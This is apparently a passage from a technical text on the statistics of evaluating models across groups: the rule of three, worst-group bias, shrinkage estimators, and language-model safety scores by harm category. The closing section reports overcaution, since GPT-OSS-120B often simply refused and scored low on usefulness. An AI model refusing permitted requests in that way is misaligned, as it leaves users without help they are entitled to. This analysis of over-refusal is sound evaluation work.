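A search for failing groups can miss one because the test set contains too few cases from it. The number of test cases needed depends on the group's prevalence and failure rate, and on whether the tester wants to see a failure, put an upper bound on the failure rate, or compare that rate with another group's.

### Seeing a first failure

Suppose a group has prevalence w and failure rate r. A randomly drawn input is a failure from that group with probability wr, so n random inputs include no such failure with probability (1 − wr)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs this probability to be 5% or less, which gives

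n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − wr) ≈ 3/(wr)

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − x) is close to −x when x is small.

In the two-group example, group B has a prevalence of 0.1% and a failure rate of 20%, so wr is 0.0002 and the tester needs about 15,000 random inputs. A tester who can draw inputs directly from B needs only 14.

A tester can't identify the failing group from one failure. The 15,000 random inputs would produce about three failures from B and one or two from A, with nothing to show which group each came from. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least five failures from B, the tester would need about 46,000 random inputs, which would also produce about five failures from A. The tester would still have to notice what the failures from B had in common.

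### The rule of three

A test may also produce no failures at all. If the true failure rate is r, this happens with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for r gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n test cases from a group produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the group's failure rate is about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to the researchers Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The limit is about 3% after 100 cases without a failure and about 0.3% after 1,000. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

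Drug researchers use the rule to interpret trials in which nobody had a particular side effect. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study planned for 1,250 patients who received the painkiller methoxyflurane. If none of them had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. They expected about 16 cases even without the drug, so they added a comparison group.

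*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one sex or age range. In that case, n is the number of cases from the subgroup. If a model makes no errors on 1,000 patients, 20 of whom are over 80, the upper limit is 0.3% for all patients but about 14% for the over-80s. (For 20 cases the exact formula is better, since *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the approximation only for samples larger than 30.)

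*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. The same question applies to model testing. If a grader catches only half of a model's failures, finding none in n cases supports an upper limit on the failure rate of 6/n instead of 3/n.

### Comparing two groups

Comparing failure rates takes more cases than seeing a failure. When a tester examines n cases from each of two groups with true failure rates r₁ and r₂, the observed difference between the rates has a standard error of

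√[(r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂))/n]

At the usual 5% significance level, the observed difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of this, known as 80% power, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.80 in total. Solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80, before rounding. To distinguish a failure rate of 10% from one of 5%, a tester needs about 430 cases per group. If the smaller group makes up 1% of inputs, about 43,000 random inputs would supply them.

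| Failure rates | Cases per group | Random inputs if the smaller group is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 5% | 73 | 7,300 |
| 10% and 5% | 432 | 43,200 |
| 7% and 5% | 2,210 | 221,000 |
| 6% and 5% | 8,160 | 816,000 |

The tester needs fewer cases when comparing the small group with everyone else. A large random sample would measure everyone else's failure rate almost exactly, so nearly all the uncertainty would come from the small group. The tester would then need about 280 cases from the small group, or 28,000 random inputs, to distinguish a 10% failure rate from a 5% one.

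Published comparisons often use far fewer cases than these. The chest X-ray model missed 39% of 23 badly positioned PICCs and 22% of 32 badly positioned neck lines. If those were its true miss rates, a study would need about 108 of each to have 80% power to detect the difference.

Only the cases with the disease count toward sensitivity. In the 2026 study of enlarged hearts, Bissoto and colleagues tested their model on 22,281 X-rays, of which 711 came from morbidly obese patients. The model's sensitivity was 47% both overall and for this group, but the margin of error was 2 percentage points overall and 8 for the group. The model could therefore miss enlarged hearts noticeably more or less often in these patients than overall without the test showing it.

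### Why the lowest score is misleading

So far the tester has chosen which groups to compare before seeing the results. Worst-group accuracy, instead, is the accuracy of whichever group turned out to score lowest, and the more groups there are, the more likely one of them scored badly by chance.

Suppose a test set has 20 groups of 50 cases each, and the model's true accuracy is 90% on every group. The model has a 2.5% chance of scoring 80% or less on any given group, but a 39% chance of doing so on at least one of the 20. The lowest of the 20 scores averages about 81.5%. A tester who reported that score as the worst-group accuracy would show a gap of more than eight points between the worst group and the model's overall accuracy, when the true accuracy is the same for every group.

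The bias grows as the tester divides the same data into more groups. The table shows this for 1,000 test cases and a true accuracy of 90% in every group.

| Groups | Cases per group | Average lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 87.5% |
| 20 | 50 | 81.5% |
| 100 | 10 | 61% |

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that this problem affects many summaries of group performance. They split 5,000 simulated people equally into groups, varying the number of groups from 5 to 150, and tested six measures, including the gap between the best and worst groups and the variance across groups. All six overstated the true differences, and the error grew with the number of groups. A tester could therefore conclude that a model's accuracy varies more by language than by age only because there are more languages (40) than age bands (15).

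The variance is the easiest of these measures to correct. The variance of the observed scores is, on average, the true variance between groups plus the average sampling variance, so Lum and colleagues subtract an estimate of the second part:

corrected variance = variance of observed scores − average of s²

where s is the standard error of each group's score. In the example with 20 groups of 50, s² is 0.9 × 0.1/50, or 0.0018. The observed scores would have a variance of about 0.0018 too, so the corrected variance would be close to zero, its true value.

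Putting a confidence interval around this number requires a second correction. A common method is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the test data, with replacement, and recalculates the number for each. Each new sample adds random variation to the variation already in the original data. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people and checked how often the 95% intervals contained the true variance.

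| True accuracy | No correction | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in every group | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| From 10% to 90% | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |

The correction can change the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict from US census records whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared its performance across races and age bands, the smallest of which made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. Without correction, the intervals indicated that the model's ability to identify high earners differed between groups. The corrected intervals included zero, which is consistent with no difference. The model's performance may still have differed, since a test with so few people in some groups could easily miss a real difference.

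The corrected variance also doesn't identify the worst group or estimate its accuracy. For that, a tester can retest the lowest-scoring group on new cases. In the simulated example, its second score would average 90%.

### Worst-group accuracy on larger benchmarks

Waterbirds and CelebA have only four groups each, which limits the bias from picking the lowest score. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark with many more groups. They redrew photographs of subjects such as birds, plants and aircraft in different visual styles, and made each combination of subject class and style a group. K classes and K styles give K² groups, so raising K from 2 to 12 increases the number from 4 to 144.

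On two of the smaller datasets, worst-group accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero as K increased, although average accuracy stayed relatively high. Mussard and colleagues attribute part of the fall to chance. They approximate the expected lowest score as

μ − σ√(2 ln K²)

where μ is the mean of the group scores and σ is their standard deviation. For 20 groups of 50 cases, putting 20 in place of K² gives 79.6%, slightly below the exact 81.5%. Chance is not the only cause, because a larger K also gives the model more classes to tell apart and creates more chances for one group to be truly difficult.

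The number of groups, K, also changed which training methods did best. Group DRO had the highest worst-group accuracy on two datasets when K was small, but subsampling overtook it at K = 8. At K = 12, none of the methods that train without group labels did significantly better than standard training on any of the eight datasets.

A noisy worst-group score is also a poor guide for choosing training settings. Mussard and colleagues propose averaging the three lowest group accuracies on the validation set instead. With 64 groups, this raised worst-group test accuracy on five of six datasets. The largest gain was on birds, from 84.2% to 94.2%, but several of the other gains were within the margin of error. With 16 groups, it helped on only three datasets.

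### Guarantees for many groups at once

A tester who reports scores for many groups may want confidence limits that all hold together. The simplest way to get them is the Bonferroni correction. With this correction, distinguishing 10% from 5% with 80% power takes about 430 cases per group for one comparison, 820 for 20 comparisons, and 1,350 for 1,275 comparisons.

The correction is therefore fairly cheap. Having more groups is expensive mainly because each one is a smaller share of the data. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, proved that when groups are equally common, the number of random cases needed to tell whether any group differs from the average by at least ε grows in proportion to

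number of groups / ε²

Each extra yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, and so doubles the number of test cases needed. Better analysis of randomly sampled cases cannot avoid this growth.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore propose testing the average gap over a fixed fraction of the groups, those with the largest gaps. With random sampling, the number of test cases needed then grows no faster than the square root of the number of groups. But this average can be small even when one group is badly served. With 1,024 equally weighted groups, the worst 5% is 51 groups. If one of them has a gap of 50 percentage points and the rest have none, the average gap is only about one point.

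Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, kept the focus on individual groups and used the bootstrap to find limits that hold for all of them together. To get lower limits on accuracy, a tester would:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the test data, with replacement.
2. For each group, calculate how far its accuracy in the new dataset exceeds its accuracy in the original, relative to the noise expected for a group of that size.
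3. Record the largest result across all groups.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and find the value that 95% of the recorded results stay below.
5. Use this value to set the margin below each group's observed accuracy.

Overlapping groups share cases, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. The bootstrap accounts for this and the Bonferroni correction does not, so the bootstrap can give tighter limits.

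In one demonstration, Cherian and Candès used 4,000 test points to check a model's prediction intervals, which should contain the true answer 90% of the time. They checked 1,275 overlapping ranges of an input that ran from 0 to 5. They could say with 95% confidence that the intervals contained the true answer at least 80.2% of the time in every range of length 1, and at least 83.0% of the time in every range of length 2.

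These guarantees become exact only as the test set grows. In simulations, limits that should have all held at once 90% of the time did so 84% of the time with 100 test cases and 88% of the time with 1,600.

The limits are also weak for small groups. In the version Cherian and Candès used, the margin grows in the usual way as a group shrinks to 1% of the data. Below that, halving the group's size makes the margin four times as wide. For a group like B, at 0.1%, the margin would be 100 times as wide as for a group at 1% with similar variation, so the limit would be useless.

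Cherian and Candès distinguish certifying that a model performs adequately on a group from flagging a group for attention. They consider a false certificate more harmful than a false flag, so they use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method for flags.

One audit examined COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people. It looked for groups defined by race, sex and age in which the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated high-risk was at least five percentage points above average. The audit limited the expected share of false flags among all flags to 10%, and it flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Earlier work had focused on race, and the audit showed that among African-American defendants the problem was concentrated in the young.

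### Testing rare groups more heavily

If testers can tell which group an input belongs to before they test it, they can draw extra inputs from rare groups instead of sampling at random. They can then estimate the aggregate failure rate by averaging the groups' failure rates, weighted by prevalence.

Suppose a tester can run 10,000 inputs in the two-group example and draws 1,000 of them from B. Random sampling would provide ten inputs from B, giving its failure rate a standard error of about 12.6 percentage points. With 1,000 inputs, the standard error falls to 1.3 points. The test would produce about 201 failures, and dividing by 10,000 would give an aggregate failure rate of 2%. Weighting A's rate by 99.9% and B's by 0.1% gives the correct 0.03%. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 0.011 points, compared with 0.017 for a random sample, because B contributes most of the failures.

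The tester needs B's prevalence to calculate these weights, but can estimate it from ungraded inputs. An error in this estimate would distort the aggregate rate but not B's own rate.

Ji, Logan and colleagues (2020), in *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers*, worked out how to divide a testing budget to estimate every group's accuracy, when errors in larger groups count for more. The number of cases from each group should be proportional to

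√[w × r(1 − r)]

This rule would assign about 56% of the test cases to B, which makes up only 0.1% of inputs, because A's failure rate is close to zero and varies little from sample to sample.

This formula requires the failure rates that the test is supposed to measure. Ji and colleagues therefore adjust the sampling as results come in. To find the least accurate group, their algorithm keeps a probability distribution for each group's accuracy. At each step it draws a random value from every distribution, tests one more case from the group with the lowest value, and updates that group's distribution. If all accuracies were equally likely at the start, a group with eight correct answers and two errors would have an expected accuracy of 75%.

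This method, called Thompson sampling, concentrates on groups that seem weak but still occasionally tests groups with few results. In experiments on images and text, Ji and colleagues needed significantly fewer labelled cases than with simpler sampling. Their groups were often the model's predicted classes, which a tester knows before anyone labels the case. For a group such as patients without chest drains, someone would first have to identify which patients have drains.

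### Testing without group labels

Comparisons, simultaneous limits and both kinds of targeted sampling require group labels. A tester without them can still use 3/(wr) to decide how many random inputs to test, and can combine the rule of three with the cap of p/w. If n random inputs produce no failures, the aggregate failure rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. Every group with a prevalence of at least w therefore has a failure rate of at most

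3/(nw)

This limit covers all such groups at once, including those nobody has thought of, so it needs no correction for the number of groups. But to show that the failure rate is at most 1% in every group that makes up at least 0.1% of inputs, a tester would need 300,000 random inputs with no failures. With one failure, the requirement rises to about 474,000 inputs, and with three, to about 775,000.

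More random testing can't establish this for the system in the two-group example. Its aggregate failure rate is 0.03%, so the limit for a group of B's size would stay at about 30% no matter how many inputs the tester used.

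## Estimating failure rates in groups with few test cases

If a group has only ten test cases, a model's observed failure rate on that group can be far from its true rate. When collecting more cases is impractical, an evaluator can borrow information from related groups, on the assumption that their failure rates tend to be similar. Official statisticians use the same approach, called small-area estimation, when a national survey reaches only a few people in each town.

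The usual tool is a hierarchical model, which treats the groups' true failure rates as draws from one distribution. It estimates that distribution from all the groups, then moves each group's observed rate towards the distribution's mean. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage, or partial pooling.

### The beta-binomial model

Suppose results from other groups suggest that failure rates are usually around 2%. An evaluator can express this as a prior, a distribution of plausible rates before any results from the new group arrive. A beta distribution is convenient here because it acts like a set of imaginary test cases. With a prior worth 2 failures in 100 cases, the estimate for a group with f failures in n real cases is

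(f + 2)/(n + 100)

| Result | Group's own rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 10 | 0% | 1.8% |
| 3 failures in 10 | 30% | 4.5% |
| 30 failures in 100 | 30% | 16.0% |
| 300 failures in 1,000 | 30% | 27.5% |

The estimate is a weighted average of the group's own failure rate and the prior mean of 2%. With n test cases, the group's own rate has a weight of n/(n + 100), which is 9% for 10 cases and 91% for 1,000.

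The prior should contain more imaginary cases when the groups have more similar failure rates. A prior of 2 failures in 100 cases implies that true failure rates have a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points across groups. A prior of 0.2 failures in 10 cases has the same 2% average but a standard deviation of 4.2 points, and it would raise the estimate for the group with 3 failures in 10 cases to 16%. A hierarchical model estimates the spread from the data, but the estimate is imprecise when there are only a handful of groups.

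*Don't Pass@k* (2025) gives similar formulas for testing language models, including tests that grade answers on more than two levels.

### The Fay–Herriot estimator

Shrinking every group towards the same rate ignores anything else the evaluator knows about the groups. In 1979, Robert Fay and Roger Herriot estimated incomes in small American communities by combining each place's survey result with a prediction from a regression on other data. Applied to failure rates, their estimator is

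estimate = γ × group's own rate + (1 − γ) × regression prediction

γ = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the group's own rate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates around the regression's predictions. The group's own rate therefore gets more weight when the group has many cases or when the regression predicts poorly.

Suppose a model fails on 20% of a group's 25 cases, the regression predicts 5%, and τ is 3 points. Then s is 8 points, γ is 0.12, and the estimate is 6.8%. With 400 cases and the same failure rate, s would be 2 points, γ would be 0.69, and the estimate would be 15.4%.

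The evaluator has to estimate both s and τ. A group with no failures appears to have a standard error of zero, which would make γ equal to 1 and the estimate 0%, even with only five cases. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues avoid this by estimating the per-case variance from all groups together, then dividing it by each group's size. The evaluator can estimate τ² with a variance correction like that of Lum and colleagues. If the corrected variance is zero or negative, γ is zero and every group gets its predicted rate.

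### Tests on medical models

Researchers can test these methods on a large dataset by treating its group results as the truth and checking how well each method recovers them from a small sample of the data.

*Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) estimates how well a model that gives each patient a risk score performs in groups with few test cases. The method fits a second model that describes how the scores vary with a patient's group, medical measurements and true outcome. It then simulates many scores for each group and calculates the group's AUC, false positive rate and precision from them.

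One test drew samples of 1,000 to 10,000 from 5 million simulated people with the demographics of the US population. The other drew ten samples of 5,000 patients from 96,229 hospital admissions of people with diabetes. In all six versions of the simulation, at least one of the models gave more accurate estimates than those based only on each group's own results. The estimates improved most for the smallest groups and little for large ones.

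However, a badly chosen model could give worse estimates than no model. When the simulated scores depended on combinations of attributes, a model that only added up the effect of each attribute estimated AUC with much larger errors than the raw results did. Miller and colleagues recommend checking how well the second model predicts scores it has not seen, and using a group's raw results if it predicts poorly. That check is also unreliable when the group has only a few cases.

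The next table shows how often 95% confidence intervals for a group's AUC contained the true value. The simulation column covers the most complex version of the simulation.

| Method | Simulation | Hospital data |
|---|---|---|
| Raw group results | 92% | 95% |
| Demographics only | 46% | 22% |
| Demographics and medical data | 54% | 87% |
| As above, with pairs of attributes | 87% | 89% |

For precision in the same simulation, the 95% intervals from each of Miller and colleagues' models contained the true value at most 54% of the time, compared with 77% for the raw results. Miller and colleagues call their intervals slightly overconfident, which is accurate only for the best of them.

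Herlihy and colleagues used the same hospital records to evaluate a model that predicts whether a patient will return within 30 days. They treated the model's results on 73,988 admissions as the true values and drew 20 samples of 5,000 admissions. Nearly half of the 32 groups defined by race, age and gender had fewer than 25 cases in a sample, and one, Hispanic women over 80, had six.

Their method, structured regression, predicts each group's result from its race, age and gender, its average medical history, and a separate term for the group itself. It minimises

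Σ (prediction − group's own result)²/s² + λ × (sum of the coefficients' absolute sizes)

When λ = 0, each group's prediction equals its own result, and when λ is very large, every group gets the same weighted average. Herlihy and colleagues chose λ by testing different values on data left out of the fitting.

Structured regression was substantially more accurate than the raw results across six performance measures, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as intended. In the same test, the method from Miller and colleagues was less accurate, and its intervals missed the true value too often. Two much simpler shrinkage methods, including a version of Fay–Herriot without predictors, did about as well as structured regression. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from pooling the groups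 rather than from the particular formula.

*SureMap* extends the approach to organisations that use the same model. A hospital could combine its own results with group averages from other hospitals without seeing their patient records. Adding outside data made the estimates more accurate in every setting tested, even when the data came from only one other organisation. Without outside data, the method improved significantly on earlier ones only in some settings.

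### Language model evaluations

Language model evaluators have started to use the same methods, partly because a single task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars to run. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a hierarchical framework from the UK AI Security Institute for evaluations that may have fewer than 20 results each.

One demonstration used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task. Models usually succeeded on every attempt at a task or failed on all of them. Ten attempts at one task therefore provide little more information than a single attempt about how a model would do on other tasks, and treating them as ten independent cases would overstate the certainty of the results. Luettgau and colleagues used a beta-binomial model that gives each task its own success rate.

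The choice of prior matters a lot with so little data. Under the framework's prior in another demonstration, success rates in different subject areas would probably differ by only about 0.1 on the log-odds scale. If that were the true spread, the estimate for a subject with ten questions, half of them answered correctly, would give only about 2% weight to that subject's own result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, a log-odds gap of 1.8. The estimates still matched the observed scores closely because the test had 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. With ten of each, the prior could have hidden much of the gap.

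These demonstrations use real benchmarks with unknown true success rates, so they can't measure how much the method reduces error. A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, reports that hierarchical estimates of how reasoning effort affects performance were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. This stability is useful but doesn't guarantee accuracy, because an estimate can also be stable by staying close to a wrong prior.

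*DEPART* (2026) uses a hierarchical model to study language models' accuracy in different languages, where many combinations of language and benchmark have only one result. The statistics package in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) instead reports nothing when there are fewer than 15 cases, which prevents misleading estimates but leaves the smallest groups without any estimate.

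### Why shrinkage can hide the worst group

Shrinkage lowers the average error by moving extreme results toward the overall average, and a failing group's result is usually extreme. Suppose 50 groups have ten test cases each, and a model fails on 2% of inputs in 49 of them and 20% in the other. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of each estimate, in percentage points.

| | Group's own rate | Estimate with the 2-in-100 prior |
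|---|---|---|
| Ordinary group | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Failing group | 12.6 | 16.4 |
| All 50 groups | 4.7 | 2.4 |

Shrinkage halves the error across all groups but increases it for the failing one. The failing group's observed rate is as likely to be too low as too high, but its shrunken estimate is always below the true rate of 20%. Even if the model failed on all ten cases, the estimate would be only 10.9%. The estimate averages 3.6% with ten cases, and the group would need about 80 cases for that average to reach 10%.

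The evaluations of structured regression and *SureMap* averaged errors across groups, so they could miss this problem. *SureMap* uses mean absolute error partly because outliers affect it less, but this also reduces the effect of a large error on one failing group.

Herlihy and colleagues saw the same pull towards the average in 4,282 recordings of 105 people, transcribed by five commercial speech recognition systems. Black men had the highest word error rate and white women the lowest, and structured regression moved both estimates towards the average. The pull was stronger when they counted each speaker as one case, because the groups were then much smaller. The true error rates are unknown, so the adjusted figures may be more accurate, but they make the gap between groups look smaller.

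Some adjustment is reasonable because the worst of many observed scores tends to exaggerate how badly that group does. But a group with three failures in ten cases may have been unlucky or may really have a high failure rate, and the model's estimate depends largely on the prior. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) cautions that partial pooling does not by itself correct a misspecified model.

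### Better predictors

If the regression can predict which groups will fail, shrinkage pulls their estimates towards a high failure rate. In the Fay–Herriot example with 25 cases, raising the regression's prediction from 5% to 15% would raise the estimate from 6.8% to 15.6%.

Estimating a small group's failure rate from larger groups that share its attributes requires knowing what causes the failures. A model may also work well on each attribute separately but fail on their combination. For Microsoft's program in the Buolamwini and Gebru study, adding the effects of gender (1.7 points) and skin type (6.0 points) would predict an error rate of 7.7% for darker-skinned women, but the observed rate was 20.8%. A regression can include a term for each combination, but estimating that term requires data from the small group itself.

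### Priors that allow for outliers

An evaluator can also choose a prior that allows a few groups to differ greatly from the rest. A heavy-tailed prior gives extreme rates more probability, and a mixture prior combines separate distributions for ordinary and failing groups.

Suppose 95% of groups follow the prior worth 2 failures in 100 cases and 5% follow a prior worth 2 failures in 10. A group with no failures in ten cases then has an estimated failure rate of 1.9%, almost the same as with the first prior alone. For a group with three failures in ten cases, the probability that it follows the second prior rises from 5% to 80%, and its estimated failure rate is 21% instead of the 4.5% given by the first prior alone.

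The drawback is more false alarms. A group with two failures in ten cases would get an estimated failure rate of 9.5%, and about 1.6% of groups with a true rate of 2% would have two or more failures by chance. The estimate also depends on the share of groups the evaluator assumes are failing. If that share were 0.5% instead of 5%, the estimate for three failures in ten would fall from 21% to 10%. A dataset with few failing groups provides little evidence about the share.

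*Externally Controlled Trials* (2026), a review of medical trial methods, describes two related approaches. One borrows less from other groups when results vary widely between groups, which makes estimates for ordinary groups noisier too. The other clusters groups with similar results and borrows only within each cluster. A single failing group might then be alone in its cluster, and its estimate would be as noisy as its raw rate.

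### Upper limits

The estimates so far are averages of the posterior, the distribution of plausible rates after combining the prior with the data. An evaluator who is worried about underestimating failures can instead report a high percentile of that distribution, such as the 95th. With the 2-in-100 prior, there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 8.2% for the group with three failures in ten, and below 4.3% for the group with none.

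Another option is to calculate the probability that a group's true failure rate exceeds a chosen limit. The group with three failures has an estimated rate of 4.5%, which is below a limit of 5%, but its true rate has a 36% chance of being above that limit. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) uses a similar rule for health interventions, accepting a subgroup only if the probability of a large enough benefit is high.

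A cautious rule will flag more groups that turn out to be fine. It also relies on the same prior, so it can still be much too optimistic. The 8.2% limit would exclude the failing group's true rate of 20%, whereas without any borrowing, the upper limit for three failures in ten is 61% at the same confidence level.

### Estimators for ranks and extremes

Estimates that are best for each group separately may poorly describe the groups as a set. If every group has ten cases and the true rates follow the 2-in-100 prior, the observed rates have 3.3 times the spread of the true rates, and the shrunken estimates have 0.3 times. A count of the groups above a high threshold would therefore be too high with the observed rates and too low with the shrunken estimates.

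Shrinkage can also change how groups of different sizes rank. A group with three failures in ten cases gets an estimate of 4.5%, while a group with 20 failures in 200 gets 7.3%, although the smaller group's observed rate is three times as high.

Shen and Louis proposed "triple-goal" estimates in 1998 to balance accuracy for each group, the groups' ranking and the spread of their rates. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) and *Prediction of Ordered Random Effects in a Simple Small Area Model* (2009) describe the procedure:

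1. Average the groups' posterior distributions to estimate how the true rates are spread.
2. Take as many evenly spaced percentiles from this average as there are groups.
3. Calculate each group's expected rank from the posteriors.
4. Give the highest percentile to the group ranked worst, the next highest to the second worst, and so on.

With 50 groups, the worst-ranked group gets the 99th percentile of the averaged distribution. If that distribution matched the 2-in-100 prior, the group's estimated failure rate would be 6.5%, which is higher than the 4.5% estimate for three failures in ten but still far below 20%.

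The estimates are not the best for any one of the three goals, and they depend heavily on the prior. *Prediction of Ordered Random Effects in a Simple Small Area Model* adds that the method generally needs numerical computation and is not robust to wrong assumptions. With few cases per group, it may also assign the highest failure rate to the wrong group.

### Groups that nobody has defined

These methods can estimate failure rates only for groups that someone has defined, because they need to know which test cases belong to each group. In the pneumothorax dataset, a hierarchical model could have produced precise estimates by sex and age and still missed the failure on patients without chest drains.

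## Language model safety scores by harm category and dialect

Language model safety tests usually sort prompts by category of harm, such as fraud or self-harm, so evaluators can score each category separately. They rarely have labels for the user's dialect. A single overall score averages over harm categories and dialects.

### How category sizes affect the score

To produce a safety score, an evaluator writes harmful prompts for each category and sends them to a model. A grader, usually another language model, marks each answer safe or unsafe, and the evaluator reports the share of answers given each mark. Each category's weight is its share of the prompts, which the benchmark's designers set when they decide how many prompts to write for it.

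In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open-weight models on DiagSafe, a benchmark of 3,489 English and Chinese prompts. The overall unsafe rate was 12.1% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.5% for Qwen3.5-397B. The published percentages imply that two of the 11 categories, sexual content and violent or illegal activities, make up more than 40% of the prompts, while manipulation makes up about 2%. With the same answers, weighting the categories equally would lower GPT-OSS-120B's rate to 10.6% and raise Qwen3.5-397B's to 9.1%, shrinking the gap from 3.6 percentage points to 1.6.

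Some evaluators do count categories equally. Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, wrote a policy for each of ten domains and used a commercial tool, Aymara AI, to generate 25 prompts per domain. He discarded 24 prompts that the tool had graded inconsistently. The table shows the share of safe answers from 20 commercial models in May and June 2025.

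| Domain | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 95.7% | 77.3% | 100% |
| Malicious use | 91.8% | 68.0% | 100% |
| Hate speech and bias | 91.1% | 68.2% | 100% |
| Illegal activities | 84.6% | 52.0% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 79.5% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Copyright | 76.6% | 27.3% | 100% |
| Child and animal abuse | 75.0% | 43.5% | 95.7% |
| Sexually explicit content | 60.0% | 8.7% | 100% |
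| Unqualified professional advice | 53.8% | 20.0% | 90.0% |
| Privacy and impersonation | 24.3% | 9.1% | 45.5% |

The average of the ten domains, weighted equally, is 73.2%. Giving half of the weight to the three safest domains would raise it to about 79%, and giving half to the three least safe would lower it to about 65%. None of these weightings reflects how often people send such requests.

### Models that fail in different categories

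The lowest-ranked model in this test, Cohere's Command R, gave safe answers to 52.4% of prompts on average but 90.9% of those about misinformation. The highest-ranked, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, averaged 86.2% but scored only 45.5% on privacy and impersonation. The overall ranking could badly mislead someone choosing a model for a particular use.

The individual scores are imprecise because each domain had only 20 to 25 prompts. Claude Haiku 3.5's 45.5% is 10 safe answers out of 22, which is compatible with a true rate of about 24% to 68%. The low privacy scores also depend on Contreras's policy, which forbids any content falsely attributed to a real person. He notes that developers may regard some of this content as satire.

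Contreras found significant differences between domains, but no two models differed significantly after he corrected for the number of comparisons. He suggests that the sample was too small. His test also made differences between models harder to detect, because it treated the large differences between domains as noise even though every model faced the same prompts. Removing those differences from the published figures raises the F statistic for models from 1.68 to about 6.4. Models more than about 21 points apart, including the first- and last-ranked, would then differ significantly. The results are from 2025 models, and Contreras works for the company that makes the tool.

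Li and colleagues compared three models with similar overall unsafe rates. The table shows the categories they highlighted and cybersecurity, which had the largest gap between models. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and in DiagSafe it also includes explosives.

| Unsafe answers | Kimi-K2.6 | MiniMax-M3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 18.6% | 18.9% | 20.9% |
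| Violent and illegal activities | 25.3% | 25.0% | 25.2% |
| – Animal welfare and regulated activities | 39.5% | 36.8% | 31.2% |
| Cybersecurity and attacks on AI | 24.3% | 20.4% | 30.4% |
| Intellectual property | 22.3% | 27.3% | 22.5% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 13.0% | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| CBRN | 16.1% | 18.8% | 13.7% |
| – Radiological and nuclear | 17.8% | 26.0% | 11.6% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest overall unsafe rate of the three models but the lowest on CBRN. The models were within 0.3 points on violent and illegal activities, but they differed by 8.3 points on one of its subcategories, which covers animal abuse and gambling. Category scores can hide differences between models, just as an overall score can.

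However, chance could explain many of these gaps. The radiological and nuclear rates correspond to 13 unsafe answers out of 50 for MiniMax-M3 and 5 out of 43 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a difference that is not significant even before correcting for multiple comparisons. The ten-point gap on cybersecurity would be significant on its own, but not after correcting for comparisons of three models in 11 categories.

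Two other models in the study, Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, provide stronger evidence. Their overall unsafe rates were similar, at 27.4% and 29.9%, but their CBRN rates were 6.4% and 25.2%. Each model was tested on more than 200 CBRN prompts, so the difference in CBRN rates is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Li and colleagues measured these rates without the filters that companies often add, and with step-by-step reasoning turned off where possible. The overall rates combine ordinary harmful requests with ones hidden inside a writing or analysis task, which make up about 31% of the prompts. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the team tested later, gave unsafe answers to 5.8% of the ordinary requests and 47.5% of the hidden ones, for an overall rate of 18.5%.

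### Safe answers that are not useful

A model can also score well by refusing too much. Contreras counted refusals as safe, although only 1.7% of the answers were refusals. Li and colleagues scored usefulness separately, from 0 to 3, with a bare refusal worth 1. Qwen3.6-27B scored above 2, with an unsafe rate below 15% in every category. GPT-OSS-120B also had low unsafe rates, but most of its usefulness scores were below 1.5, which suggests it often simply refused.

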